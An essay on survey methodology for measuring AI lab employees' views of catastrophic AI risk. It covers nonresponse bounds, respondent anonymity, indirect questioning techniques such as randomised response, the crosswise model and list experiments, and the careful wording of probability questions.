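Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees answer a survey, and 120 of those 300 put the risk of catastrophe above ten per cent. The obvious headline is that 40 per cent of staff are worried. If the organiser had picked the 300 at random, the margin of error would be about five points either way.

But the 300 respondents chose to answer, and the other 700 people may hold different views. The true share who are worried could be anywhere from 12 per cent (120 out of 1,000), if none of the 700 is worried, to 82 per cent (820 out of 1,000), if all of them are.

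If n of N employees answer and k of them are worried, the true share of worried employees lies between k/N and (k + N − n)/N. The gap between these bounds is (N − n)/N, the proportion who did not answer, so only a higher response rate can narrow it. The bounds assume that everyone who answered was honest, so sensitivity bias could put the true share outside them.

The same calculation gives very wide bounds for the AI Impacts survey. Half of its respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent or more. With 15 per cent responding, the share of all contacted researchers with that view could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent. Nobody thinks either extreme is likely, and Grace has evidence against a large bias. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little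 or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI, and they had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else.

Opinions still affect who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. On the other side, a handful of people wrote to AI Impacts to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited.

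Grace's reassurances would be less convincing for a survey of lab staff. A professor risks little by telling AI Impacts that AI is dangerous, but a lab employee may feel unsafe replying because of how dangerous they think AI is.

The best remedy is to follow up with a random sample of the people who did not answer. Suppose the organiser picks 100 of the 700 silent employees, offers each $500 and telephones those who hesitate. Eighty now answer, and 16 of them are worried. Between 16 and 36 of the 100 are therefore worried, depending on the 20 who still have not answered. That scales up to between 112 and 252 of the 700. Adding the 120 worried employees who had already answered gives 232 to 372, or 23 to 37 per cent of the whole staff. Sampling error adds five or six points at each end, but the range is still far narrower than 12 to 82 per cent.

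This costs $40,000 in payments and reduces anonymity, because the organiser has to know who has not answered in order to follow up with them. Employees could report that they have finished on a separate form with no link to their answers, but the organiser would still hold a list of who took part. Sending reminders to everyone would avoid the need for a list, but people who have already replied may find the reminders irritating or answer twice.

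### Checking that respondents work at a lab

Anyone can tell an anonymous survey that they work at OpenAI. AIWI describes four checks against this:

- It recruits through particular routes, so the way a person enters the survey is some evidence of where they work.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer.
- It monitors how people complete the survey and looks for inconsistent navigation.
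- After collecting the data, it removes conflicting answers that suggest bad faith.

None of these proves employment. A former employee could pass the trivia test, a new recruit could fail it, and employees can forward links to friends. Without cookies or IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), AIWI would also struggle to notice one person answering repeatedly. Cryptographic proof of employment could eventually be more reliable.

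Taken literally, AIWI's description of its checks also contradicts its privacy promises. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", but its explanation of how it validates respondents includes the sentence "We monitor metadata on survey completion". Metadata is information about an answer other than its content, such as when somebody submitted it and how long they took. AIWI may mean that it stores nothing that identifies a device and looks only at things like the time spent on each page. That would be reasonable, but an employee who reads "no metadata" would not expect it.

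Timing can help identify respondents. Suppose a lab's network log shows that one employee's laptop was connected to the survey site from 14:07 to 14:13, and the survey data include a set of answers completed in those six minutes. Anyone who obtained both records could probably work out who wrote the answers. Advising respondents to use a private network protects only those who follow the advice.

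The survey could also reveal a respondent's employer despite the promise that they need not name it. If AIWI gives one link to OpenAI staff and another to Anthropic staff, the link reveals the company. A correct answer to a trivia question about one lab could do the same.

AIWI could remove most of the conflict by listing every item it stores, rounding submission times to the nearest day, and deleting them once it has screened out suspicious answers. Rounding would make scripted responses harder to detect, because a burst of fifty responses within an hour is one of the clearer signs that somebody is using a script.

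Employees who prefer to talk can book an interview over an encrypted video service. The interview is confidential but not anonymous, unless they also hide their identity from the interviewer. AIWI suggests that Gmail users create an alias by adding "+survey" to their username, but an alias such as "janedoe+survey" still shows the person's name. It also suggests Apple's Hide My Email, which does conceal the name because it generates a random address.

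### What the questions can reveal

AIWI says its questions cover four subjects: what concerns employees know of that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for disclosing them. None of these is a risk judgment, so AIWI's planned report should be more informative about how safe it feels to raise a concern than about how likely employees think a catastrophe is. That is still useful for estimating sensitivity bias, although the employees with the most to fear may be the least likely to answer.

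*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the May 2026 pledge proposal, included a survey that would have asked lab researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns. Its premise was that earlier surveys had already established that researchers had concerns.

Surveys that do ask about danger give very different pictures of what experts believe. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the main paper from the UCL survey, reports researchers' answers to an open question about the one thing that worries them most. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covers a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. MIT Sloan, whose researchers helped run it, calls it a Delphi study, a format in which experts usually see the group's answers and can then revise their own. The newsletter The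 Attack Surface summarises interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that automate AI research.

| Source | What people gave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Their one greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | A probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median of 5%, or 10% in one wording |
| Axios, on the Delphi study | A probability of catastrophe within five years for each listed risk | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
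| The Attack Surface | The most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 included automated AI research |

These groups contain different people, which explains some of the variation. But the same person could easily contribute to both the lowest and the highest figures. For example, a researcher might think that AI is certain to flood the internet with misinformation and has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. This researcher would write "misinformation" when the UCL team asks for one worry and "5 per cent" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction. If everyone held these views, the UCL team would find nobody whose main worry was existential risk, and AI Impacts would still report a median of 5 per cent.

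An open question measures what is most on people's minds, not how likely they think each danger is. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow. Few researchers named extinction as their main worry, but the question didn't let them say whether it was their second.

The 3 per cent also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam, the main person coding the 3,718 replies by hand, put 3.4 per cent under existential risk and another 4 per cent under alignment and control. The reply "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" went under a separate heading, safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) Adding safety, advanced AI and human disempowerment to the first two headings brings the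 total to as much as 12 per cent, though probably a little less because some replies fell under several headings. Malicious use, the most common worry, came to 10.6 per cent.

Asking for a probability causes the opposite problem, because it brings up a danger that the respondent may never have considered. This was part of Dietterich's complaint. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought little about the subject still gave a median of 5 per cent. That is some evidence that the result doesn't just reflect who chose to take part, but some of these respondents may have made up their number on the spot.

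The format of the answer can greatly change people's risk estimates. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than answers to the usual question. Grace replies that somebody who really believed the chance was one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent on an ordinary form, not 5. She also notes that she knows of only one such experiment. Even so, because wording can change answers this much, survey results are a weak basis for comparing labs unless every employee receives the same question.

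Respondents can also guess what the organiser wants to hear. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier poll by Rob Bensinger, produced unusually high estimates. One possible explanation he suggested was that some people might have adjusted their answers because they knew he considered the risk high. Lab employees could likewise raise their estimates for a campaigning nonprofit, or lower them for their employer.

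O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability surveys altogether, arguing that they hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. Grace agrees that the numbers are unreliable as forecasts but thinks they are useful because they disproved the common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried. It makes sense to ask lab staff both an open question and a probability question, with the open one first so that the probability question can't influence the answer. The organiser would then have to code the open answers, which took Karanam a summer, and paraphrase them before publication, because colleagues may recognise each other's writing.

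### How many want to slow down

Questions about the pace of AI development don't require respondents to estimate probabilities, but their wording matters too. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reported that in 2023 about 35 per cent of AI Impacts respondents wanted slower progress, a similar share wanted faster progress, and 27 per cent were happy with the current speed. A year later, four in ten UCL respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent said it should, according to Tech Brew.

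By the autumn of 2026, the balance of opinion seemed to have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Opinion may well have shifted after the summer's security incidents, but these three figures can't show by how much. Someone can oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" and still be content with today's speed, or want frontier labs to slow down while the rest of the field speeds up. The majority view among AI researchers also may not be the majority view among lab employees, who chose to work at the labs and may own shares in them.

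### Publishing results without exposing people

A survey can identify the people who answer it even if it doesn't ask for their names. Suppose a survey asks a 40-person team for their grade (one of four) and how long they have worked there (one of three bands). The answers divide the team into 12 groups averaging about three people, but real teams are uneven, so some groups will contain only one. If the team has a single senior engineer who joined in the past year, their manager can find that person's risk estimate just by reading the responses.

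A cell of three is hardly safer. If all three people in it put the risk above 50 per cent, their manager knows what each of them thinks. If two of them compare answers, they can work out the third. Totals can also reveal individual answers. If a lab reports that 18 of the 40 are worried, and later that 16 of the 38 outside a two-person project are worried, anyone can subtract and learn that both people on the project are worried.

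The organiser can use broader categories. Reporting grade and length of service in separate tables gives cells of about ten and thirteen people instead of three, but readers then can't tell whether long-serving senior staff are more worried than senior staff who have just joined. It is safer still not to ask for details that the results don't need, because the full data could leak or a court could demand them.

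AIWI makes every question optional, so employees can decide how much to reveal. But those most afraid of being identified may leave out their employer or role, so any breakdown by company or role could miss them.

Another common safeguard is a publication threshold, where the organiser promises in advance not to report on any group with fewer than, say, ten answers. The organiser must then also withhold the figures for some larger groups, or readers could work out the missing figure by subtracting the published ones from the total. A low response rate further limits what the organiser can report. If only 30 per cent of the 40-person team replies, the 12 answers are enough to report one figure for the team but nothing about grades.

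AIWI goes further and says it does not compare or rank companies. This gives employees less reason to make their own lab look better or a rival look worse. But if 400 of 500 answers came from Google DeepMind, readers would not know that a combined figure for all six labs mostly described that one company.

Thresholds prevent a survey from reporting small teams separately. Under a ten-answer rule, a safety team of eight would never have its own result, although its members may know more about the danger than anyone else at the lab. Indirect questions can hide individual answers from the organiser too, but they need larger groups.

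## Indirect questions that hide the individual answer

An employee who distrusts the people running a survey can lie or stay away. An indirect question lets them answer truthfully without revealing their own view, while the organiser can still estimate what share of the group holds that view. The question mixes each answer with something the organiser cannot see but can predict on average, such as a coin toss.

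Researchers mostly use randomised response, the crosswise model and the list experiment. All three formats can include the statement "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years above 10%." Suppose that 300 employees of one lab answer, and that the statement is true of 120 of them (40 per cent), the "worried" employees, and false of the other 180, the "calm" ones.

### Randomised response

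Warner published the oldest of these formats in 1965. In a version with coins, each employee tosses two coins in private. The employee responds to the statement above unless both coins land heads, in which case they respond to its opposite: "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10% or less." They tick "true" or "false" without saying which statement they are answering.

On average, three-quarters of employees get the first statement. Of the 120 worried employees, 90 get it and tick "true", while the other 30 get the opposite statement and tick "false". Of the 180 calm employees, 135 get the first statement and tick "false", while 45 get the opposite statement and tick "true". The organiser receives 135 "true" answers, or 45 per cent, and can't tell which 90 came from worried employees.

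To work backwards from this total, let p be the chance of getting the first statement, π the share of employees who are worried, and λ the share who tick "true". Then

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (2p − 1)π + 1 − p

and solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

Here that is (0.45 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5, or 40 per cent. The method fails if p is exactly one half, because worried and calm employees then tick "true" equally often.

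The coins make the result less precise. With n respondents, the observed share λ has the usual variance of a survey percentage, λ(1 − λ)/n. Dividing by 2p − 1 to get the estimate also divides the variance by (2p − 1)². Writing λ in terms of π then gives the formula that Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004) use in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*:

variance = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

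The first term is the variance of a direct question, and the second is the variance added by the coins. For 300 respondents they are 0.0008 and 0.0025, so the standard error, the square root of their sum, is about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 1,240 respondents, roughly four times as many.

### What an employer could still infer

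Suppose the lab obtains the answers with names attached, and already assumes that 40 per cent of its staff are worried. A "true" answer triples the odds that an employee is worried, because worried employees are three times as likely as calm ones to tick "true" (0.75 against 0.25). Of the 135 people who ticked "true", 90 are worried, so the lab should put the chance that any one of them is worried at 67 per cent. For someone who ticked "false", it should lower the chance to 18 per cent.

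Employees can deny being worried whichever box they ticked, but a manager deciding whom to keep off a sensitive project doesn't need proof. The 45 calm employees who ticked "true" also look suspicious, which gives calm employees a reason to break the rules too.

Stronger protection makes the estimate less precise. If p were 0.6, a "true" would raise the lab's belief that an employee is worried only from 40 to 50 per cent, but the standard error would be 14 points. At 0.9, the standard error would fall to 3.6 points, but a "true" would raise that belief to 86 per cent. Repeating the question also weakens the protection. If an employee tosses new coins every year and ticks "true" twice, a lab that can link the two answers can infer an 86 per cent chance that the employee is worried.

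The format also does nothing to hide who took part, so people who fear being seen to answer will still stay away.

On the other hand, the organiser never learns anyone's view, so a leak or a court order can't expose it with certainty. The organiser could also check openly that respondents work at a lab, because even a list of names beside the answers would leave each person's view in doubt. Employees would have to accept that the organiser knows they took part.

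### The crosswise model

Yu, Tian and Tang introduced the crosswise model in 2008 to avoid using coins. The employee reads two statements together: the one about catastrophe and a harmless one that is true of a known share of people, such as "My mother was born in October, November or December" (about a quarter). The employee then ticks either "both or neither is true" or "only one is true".

Of the 120 worried employees, 30 have mothers born in those months, so both statements are true of them. Neither statement is true of 135 of the calm employees. So 165 people, or 55 per cent, tick "both or neither". Putting λ = 0.55 and p = 0.25 into Warner's estimator gives −0.20/−0.50, which is again 40 per cent. The two methods are formally equivalent (Walzenbach and Hinz 2019, *Pouring water into wine*), so the standard error is also 5.7 points. The revealing answer is now "only one is true", which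 raises the lab's belief that an employee who ticks it is worried to 67 per cent.

The format's main attraction is that neither answer sounds like a confession. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2021) says that it "fully protects" privacy. That is correct in the sense that neither answer proves what the respondent thinks, but an answer still shifts the odds that they hold the sensitive view by a factor of three.

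The protection disappears if somebody can look up the harmless fact. An employer has its employees' birth dates on file, so it could decode every answer if the question used the respondent's own birthday. A parent's birthday is safer, though a relative or an old social media post could reveal it.

Birthdays can also make people suspicious. *Handle with Care* (Jerke, Johann and colleagues, 2020) describes dropping them from a survey of academics after interviewees in a pretest distrusted them. *The Crosswise Model for Surveys on Sensitive Topics* (Gregori, De Jong and Pieters, 2025) explains that the usual calculation requires the harmless fact to be statistically independent of the sensitive one. "I joined the company this year" would be a poor choice at a lab, because new recruits may be more or less worried than everyone else.

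Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) replaced the birthday with a memory task in *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer*. In the version they later used with athletes, respondents see five two-digit numbers and silently memorise one. They then see a second set of five, which includes either one or four numbers from the first, and the harmless statement is that the memorised number is in the second set. The software has both sets but no record of which number the person chose. An electronic coin toss would offer less protection, because the survey's operator could record the result.

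### The list experiment

Miller proposed the list experiment in a 1984 dissertation. The organiser randomly splits the 300 employees into two groups of 150. One group reads four harmless statements, for example:

- I cycle to work.
- I have worked for more than three companies.
- I speak at least three languages.
- I went to a conference this year.

One group reads four statements, and the other reads the same four plus the statement about catastrophe. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, the difference of 0.4 means that 40 per cent are worried about catastrophe.

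This format is easier to understand than the others and needs no coins or birthdays. It doesn't protect employees who give the highest or lowest count, since answering "five" to the long list reveals that they are worried and answering "zero" reveals that they are not. Organisers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true, or all false, of the same person.

The price is a large loss of precision. Only half the employees see the sensitive statement, and differences in cycling and languages obscure their answers. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, give the variance for N respondents in two equal groups as

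variance = [π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C]/(N − 1)

where V is the variance of the harmless count and C is its covariance with the sensitive answer. Using the averages they found in past studies, 0.75 for V and 0.025 for C, two groups of 150 give a standard error of about 10.6 points.

| Format, with 300 respondents and a true share of 40% | Standard error | Range that would contain 95% of estimates | Respondents needed to match a direct question |
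|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.8 points | 34% to 46% | 300 |
| Randomised response or crosswise model | 5.7 points | 29% to 51% | about 1,240 |
| List experiment, two groups of 150 | 10.6 points | 19% to 61% | about 4,200 |

Miller suggested improving the list experiment by giving everyone two lists with different harmless statements and adding the sensitive statement to one of them, chosen at random. This halves the variance and would bring the standard error down to about 7.5 points.

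### How much fear justifies the noise

Indirect questions remove the bias that fear may introduce into direct answers, but they give less precise estimates, so they are worthwhile only if the bias is large. With 300 respondents who all follow the instructions, randomised response would be closer to the truth on average than a direct question only if fear shifted the direct result by more than 5 percentage points. For a list experiment, the shift would have to be about 10 points. The threshold is lower in larger samples, and Blair and colleagues put it at 5.5 points for a list experiment with 1,000 people and 4 points with 2,000.

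They also identify four conditions that must all hold before a question suffers from sensitivity bias:

- The respondent has somebody in mind who might care about the answer.
- The respondent thinks that this person or organisation could work out what the answer was.
- The respondent believes that it prefers a particular answer.
- The respondent expects a cost for giving a different one.

A lab employee who answers a survey on a work laptop may well meet all four conditions, but one who answers on a personal phone and trusts the organiser may not meet the second. The third is also doubtful at a lab whose chief executive publicly describes the danger as serious, and may even be reversed there.

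Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects to find out how large the bias usually is. Most biases were smaller than 10 percentage points. People did not seem to hide racial or religious prejudice, which surprised the researchers. They under-reported selling their votes by about 8 points. People under authoritarian governments overstated their support for the regime by about 14 points and understated their opposition by about 8.

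The last two results are the most relevant to labs, because those respondents feared punishment by a powerful organisation rather than embarrassment. A lab can't imprison anyone, so the bias among its employees may be smaller. If it is around 8 points, randomised response with 300 people would be worth trying, but a list experiment would not. Researchers often misjudge whether their sample is large enough. In 98 of the 264 experiments, it was so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

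### Tests against the truth

These calculations assume that people follow the instructions and answer honestly once they are protected. The best way to check this is to ask about something the researcher already knows.

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found six studies of this kind from before 2001. On average, 38 per cent of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49 per cent with other methods. But in two of the six, randomised response did worse than a face-to-face interview. In one of those two, 28 per cent of answers were wrong with randomised response, compared with 16 per cent in the interviews.

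Everyone in these six studies had the trait in question, so the only possible error was to deny it. This makes randomised response look better than it is. If every respondent had ignored the instructions and ticked a box at random, the method would have estimated that half of them had the trait. That would count as an error of 50 per cent, almost as good as the 49 per cent for ordinary questions.

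Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, designed an experiment that could detect errors in both directions. They analysed data from 6,152 online workers in the United States, who each played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. In the first game, players privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right, so nobody could identify individual cheats. Because honest players should win one time in six, the researchers could still estimate that about 25 per cent cheated. In the second game, players had to roll a six on a digital die that recorded the result, and about 5 per cent cheated. The researchers then asked everyone whether they had reported honestly, with either a direct question or one of three indirect formats.

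In the first game, only 10 per cent of cheats admitted it when asked directly. The crosswise model raised this to 28 per cent, which suggests that protection makes some people more honest. But it also classified about 11 per cent of honest players as cheats, which the direct question did not do. The crosswise estimate of the cheating rate was about 15 per cent, while the true rate was about 25 per cent. About 7 of the 15 points came from real cheats and 8 came from honest players.

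In the second game, where lying was risky, about 70 per cent of cheats confessed when asked directly, and the crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points. The other two indirect formats, both variants of randomised response, did no better than direct questions in either game. One of them instructed some players to tick "yes" regardless of the truth. Some honest players refused, which made the estimated cheating rate among honest players negative.

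Online workers paid a dollar may answer more carelessly than lab researchers asked about their own field. But the experiment shows that a question format can bring the estimate closer to the truth while producing more wrong individual answers.

### Why a higher estimate is not always more honest

Most studies of indirect questions have no record of the true answers, so they compare the result with that of a direct question and assume that the higher figure is more accurate, because people hide embarrassing things. The methods look good by this standard. Randomised response gave the higher figure for 168 of the 226 questions in Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues' 32 comparative studies. Schnell and Thomas (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, examined 141 crosswise questions and found that their estimates averaged 4.9 points higher than those from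 direct questions.

Random ticking can produce the same pattern. Somebody who finds the instructions confusing and picks a box at random will choose each box about half the time. Both Warner's method and the crosswise model read a group of such people as 50 per cent worried. If a share r of respondents tick at random, the expected estimate is

(1 − r)π + 0.5r

so the bias is r(0.5 − π), a result that Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024) derive in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*. Suppose that only 5 per cent of employees hold some view and 15 per cent tick at random. The estimate will be 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 50, or about 12 per cent. A direct question might have found 4 per cent, and the organiser would conclude that two-thirds of the people with this view had been hiding it.

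Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested this by asking 1,685 members of a German online panel about things almost nobody has experienced. The crosswise model estimated that 8 per cent had received a donated organ and 5 per cent had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and 2 of 547 reported the disease.

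Walzenbach and Hinz tested the crosswise model on a behaviour that people might exaggerate, asking 1,340 residents of the German town of Konstanz whether they had given blood in the past year. If the model made people more honest, the share of reported donors should have been lower than with the direct question, but it was 18.1 per cent with the crosswise model and 11.1 per cent with the direct question.

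Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, reviewed 45 studies and concluded that the crosswise model outperforms direct questions, especially on more sensitive subjects. The average difference they found would raise a direct result of 10 per cent to about 21 per cent. But they counted a subject as more sensitive the further the direct result was from 50 per cent. Random ticking would produce the same trend, because its effect is zero at 50 per cent and grows with distance from it.

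Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, offer better evidence in defence of indirect questions. They varied both how common a trait was and whether people would want to admit to it, to separate the effect of honesty from that of random answering, and found that random answering had only a minor effect. The size of the problem probably depends on who is answering and how well the survey explains the task.

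Indirect questions can fail even with highly educated respondents. In Jerke and colleagues' survey of 15,972 academics in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 1.5 per cent admitted to manipulating data when asked directly. The estimate was −3.3 per cent from the list experiment and 9.0 per cent from the crosswise model. For submitting the same results to several journals without saying so, the direct figure was 3.0 per cent and the crosswise estimate was −7.1 per cent. A negative share is impossible, and this last one was too far below zero to be explained by chance. Academics probably resemble lab researchers more than online workers do, so engineers may not find the formats easy either.

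Lying distorts the estimate more under Warner's method than with a direct question. If 30 of the 120 worried employees lie in answer to a direct question, the estimate falls from 40 to 30 per cent. Under Warner's method, 90 of the worried employees should tick "true". If 30 of those tick "false" instead, the share of "true" answers falls from 45 to 35 per cent, and the estimate falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The drop is twice as large because the method divides by 2p − 1, which is one half here.

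### Correcting for random answers

The share of people who ticked at random is hard to measure, but an organiser who knows it can correct for it easily. In the example above, where that share is 15 per cent, subtracting 7.5 points (half of 15) from 11.75 and dividing by 0.85 gives the true 5 per cent.

Surveys can check for random answers by asking people whether they ticked at random. Between 2 and 19 per cent admitted it in the studies that Sayed and colleagues cite, but careless respondents may answer this question carelessly too.

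Atsusaka and Stevenson add a second crosswise question, called an anchor, with a sensitive statement that should be true of nobody. For a lab, the statement might be "I expect an AI catastrophe this week", paired with one about a friend's birthday falling in one of three months. If everyone pays attention, 75 per cent should tick "both or neither". If only 71.25 per cent do, the share of people paying attention is (0.7125 − 0.5)/(0.75 − 0.5), or 85 per cent.

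The correction assumes that people are equally attentive to both questions, that one question does not affect answers to the other, and that inattentive people choose each box half the time. Organisers can help meet these assumptions by randomising the order of the questions and of the boxes. The correction also adds noise, because the attentive share is an estimate. When Atsusaka and Stevenson re-examined 49 published estimates, many remained significantly different from the direct-question result only if fewer than a fifth of respondents had been inattentive.

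Sayed and colleagues (2024) tried two other corrections in four doping surveys of elite athletes, with between 325 and 915 respondents each. One gave less weight to people who finished implausibly fast. The other used a control question, "I am a licensed/accredited athlete", which should have been true of everyone. Some athletes didn't know that their sports association had licensed them, so a wrong answer could be an honest error rather than carelessness. A lab survey would need a control question about a fact that every employee knows.

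The same surveys used an extended crosswise model, which can detect people who always tick the box that feels safer. Half the respondents get a harmless statement that is true with probability p, and the other half get one that is true with probability 1 − p. If everyone follows the rules, the shares ticking "only one is true" in the two halves should add up to 100 per cent. If the shares are 50 and 60 per cent, about 10 per cent of people are ticking that box whether or not it is the correct answer. The check can't detect random ticking, which leaves the sum at 100.

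A simulation paper, *Robustness against lying of the confidence interval for a fraction of population* (2026), reports the more optimistic finding that crosswise confidence intervals keep their stated reliability when respondents lie. But it assumes that boasting and shame are equally important, which would not hold for lab employees who mostly lie in one direction.

Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues found that inattentive respondents bias both list experiments and ordinary closed questions. *Hidden figures*, a re-examination of doping surveys at two sports events, calls failure to follow the instructions the "Achilles heel" of indirect methods and recommends checking their results against other sources.

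### From yes or no to a distribution

The group "above 10 per cent" includes employees who would say 11 per cent and employees who would say 90. An organiser can recover a rough distribution by asking about several thresholds. Suppose 70 per cent of employees put the risk above 1 per cent, 40 per cent above 10 per cent, and 15 per cent above 50 per cent. Subtracting each share from the one before gives 30 per cent of employees between 1 and 10 per cent, and 25 per cent between 10 and 50 per cent.

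If each of the 300 employees answers about only one threshold, each question gets 100 answers and its standard error under Warner's method rises to nearly 10 points. The share of employees whose risk estimate falls between 10 and 50 per cent is the difference between two such results, so it combines their errors. Its standard error would be about 14 points, and its 95 per cent range would run from below zero to 52 per cent. Restoring the original precision at all three thresholds would take 900 people.

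Asking everybody all three questions avoids this but weakens the protection. On each question, an employee who puts the risk above 50 per cent is three times as likely to tick "true" as one who puts it below 1 per cent. Three "true" answers therefore multiply the odds that an employee holds the first view rather than the second by 27.

A single die would work better. The form lists four brackets: up to 1 per cent, 1 to 10, 10 to 50, and above 50. Employees who roll a one or a two tick their real bracket. Those who roll a three, four, five or six tick the first, second, third or fourth bracket respectively, whatever their view. On average, each bracket receives a sixth of all answers by chance, plus answers from a third of the people who belong there. To estimate the share of employees in a bracket, the organiser subtracts one-sixth from the observed share and multiplies the result by three.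 With 300 respondents, the estimate for a bracket that contains 25 per cent of employees has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. A tick still only triples the odds that an employee belongs in that bracket rather than in any one of the others.

The weakness is that one in six unworried employees would have to tick "above 50 per cent". Some would refuse, as honest players did in the dice experiment when instructed to tick "yes".

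### When to use them at a lab

None of these studies surveyed frontier lab staff, and only one of the 45 crosswise studies that Sagoe and colleagues reviewed sampled employees. We can therefore only guess how lab employees would respond.

At a single lab, randomised response or the crosswise model could be worthwhile if several hundred people will answer, the view in question is fairly common, and there is good reason to think fear shifts direct answers by more than 5 points. People who tick answers at random distort the estimate less when the view is common. If 40 per cent of employees are worried and 15 per cent tick at random, the estimate rises only to 41.5 per cent. But even if all 1,000 employees of a lab took part, the coin flips alone would leave a standard error of 2.7 points.

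The methods are no use for small groups. In a safety team of 30, Warner's method has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The methods also work poorly for rare views, because a few careless respondents can outnumber the people who hold them. If employees trust the organiser and can answer on their own phones, a direct question is simpler and more precise.

Comparing labs is harder than measuring one. With 300 respondents at each of two labs, the true shares would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for the organiser to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

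The most valuable use may be a pooled survey of several labs that measures sensitivity bias. The organiser would randomly assign employees to answer either the direct question or the indirect one, and would include an anchor question to correct for careless answers. If 500 people answered directly and 1,500 used Warner's method, the survey would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias of 10 points, or somewhat less because the correction adds noise. A large gap between the two groups' results would be a reason to distrust other direct surveys of lab staff, but a small gap would be reassuring only if few employees were too afraid to take part.

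## Probability estimates: rewarding honesty and checking accuracy

Suppose a survey finds that 40 per cent of a lab's employees put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Outsiders can learn little from this result unless those employees had the same catastrophe in mind and gave the number some thought. Careful wording can make estimates comparable, and scores or payments can give people a reason to answer honestly, though an honest estimate may be wrong.

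### Defining the question

Axios noted during the September 2026 argument over extinction that when people inside a lab give a 10 per cent chance of "doom", they can mean that they are very uncertain about an unprecedented technology. "Doom" covers engineered pandemics, crippling cyberattacks and systems that escape human control, so two employees who both say "10 per cent" may be thinking of different events and time periods.

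A better question would be "What is the probability that AI causes the deaths of at least ten million people before 1 January 2032, if no new law slows frontier development?" It defines the event, the deadline and the conditions.

The deadline in a survey question matters because risk accumulates. If the danger is the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years is about 5 per cent over five. Conditions matter because people who agree about the technology may disagree about politics. Suppose two employees both put the risk at 20 per cent if the race continues and 5 per cent if governments enforce a slowdown. One thinks a slowdown is 80 per cent likely, so her overall estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20, or 8 per cent. The other thinks it is 20 per cent likely, so his is 17 per cent. If the survey asked only for overall estimates, he would seem about twice as worried about AI as she is.

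*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts, fixed both problems. It set a five-year horizon and asked for estimates under two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts also divided their probability among several levels of harm, which the researchers had described in detail.

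Employees should give a range as well as a single figure. Someone who says 10 per cent but could be persuaded of anything from 1 to 50 knows much less than someone who would not move outside 8 to 12. A range is easy to interpret for a count, such as the number of security incidents next year, because the count will fall inside or outside it. Nobody can observe the "true" probability of a one-off event, so the organiser has to say what the range means. It could cover the estimates the employee might plausibly reach after a month studying the lab's best evidence.

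### The IDEA protocol

Structured elicitation is a formal procedure for collecting and combining expert estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues wrote *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* for conservation scientists, and researchers have since used the protocol for AI risk. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version in which each expert first studies the background material alone, makes an estimate and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses its disagreements. Afterwards everyone makes a second estimate, which need not differ from the first or match anyone else's, and the organiser combines the second estimates into a final result.

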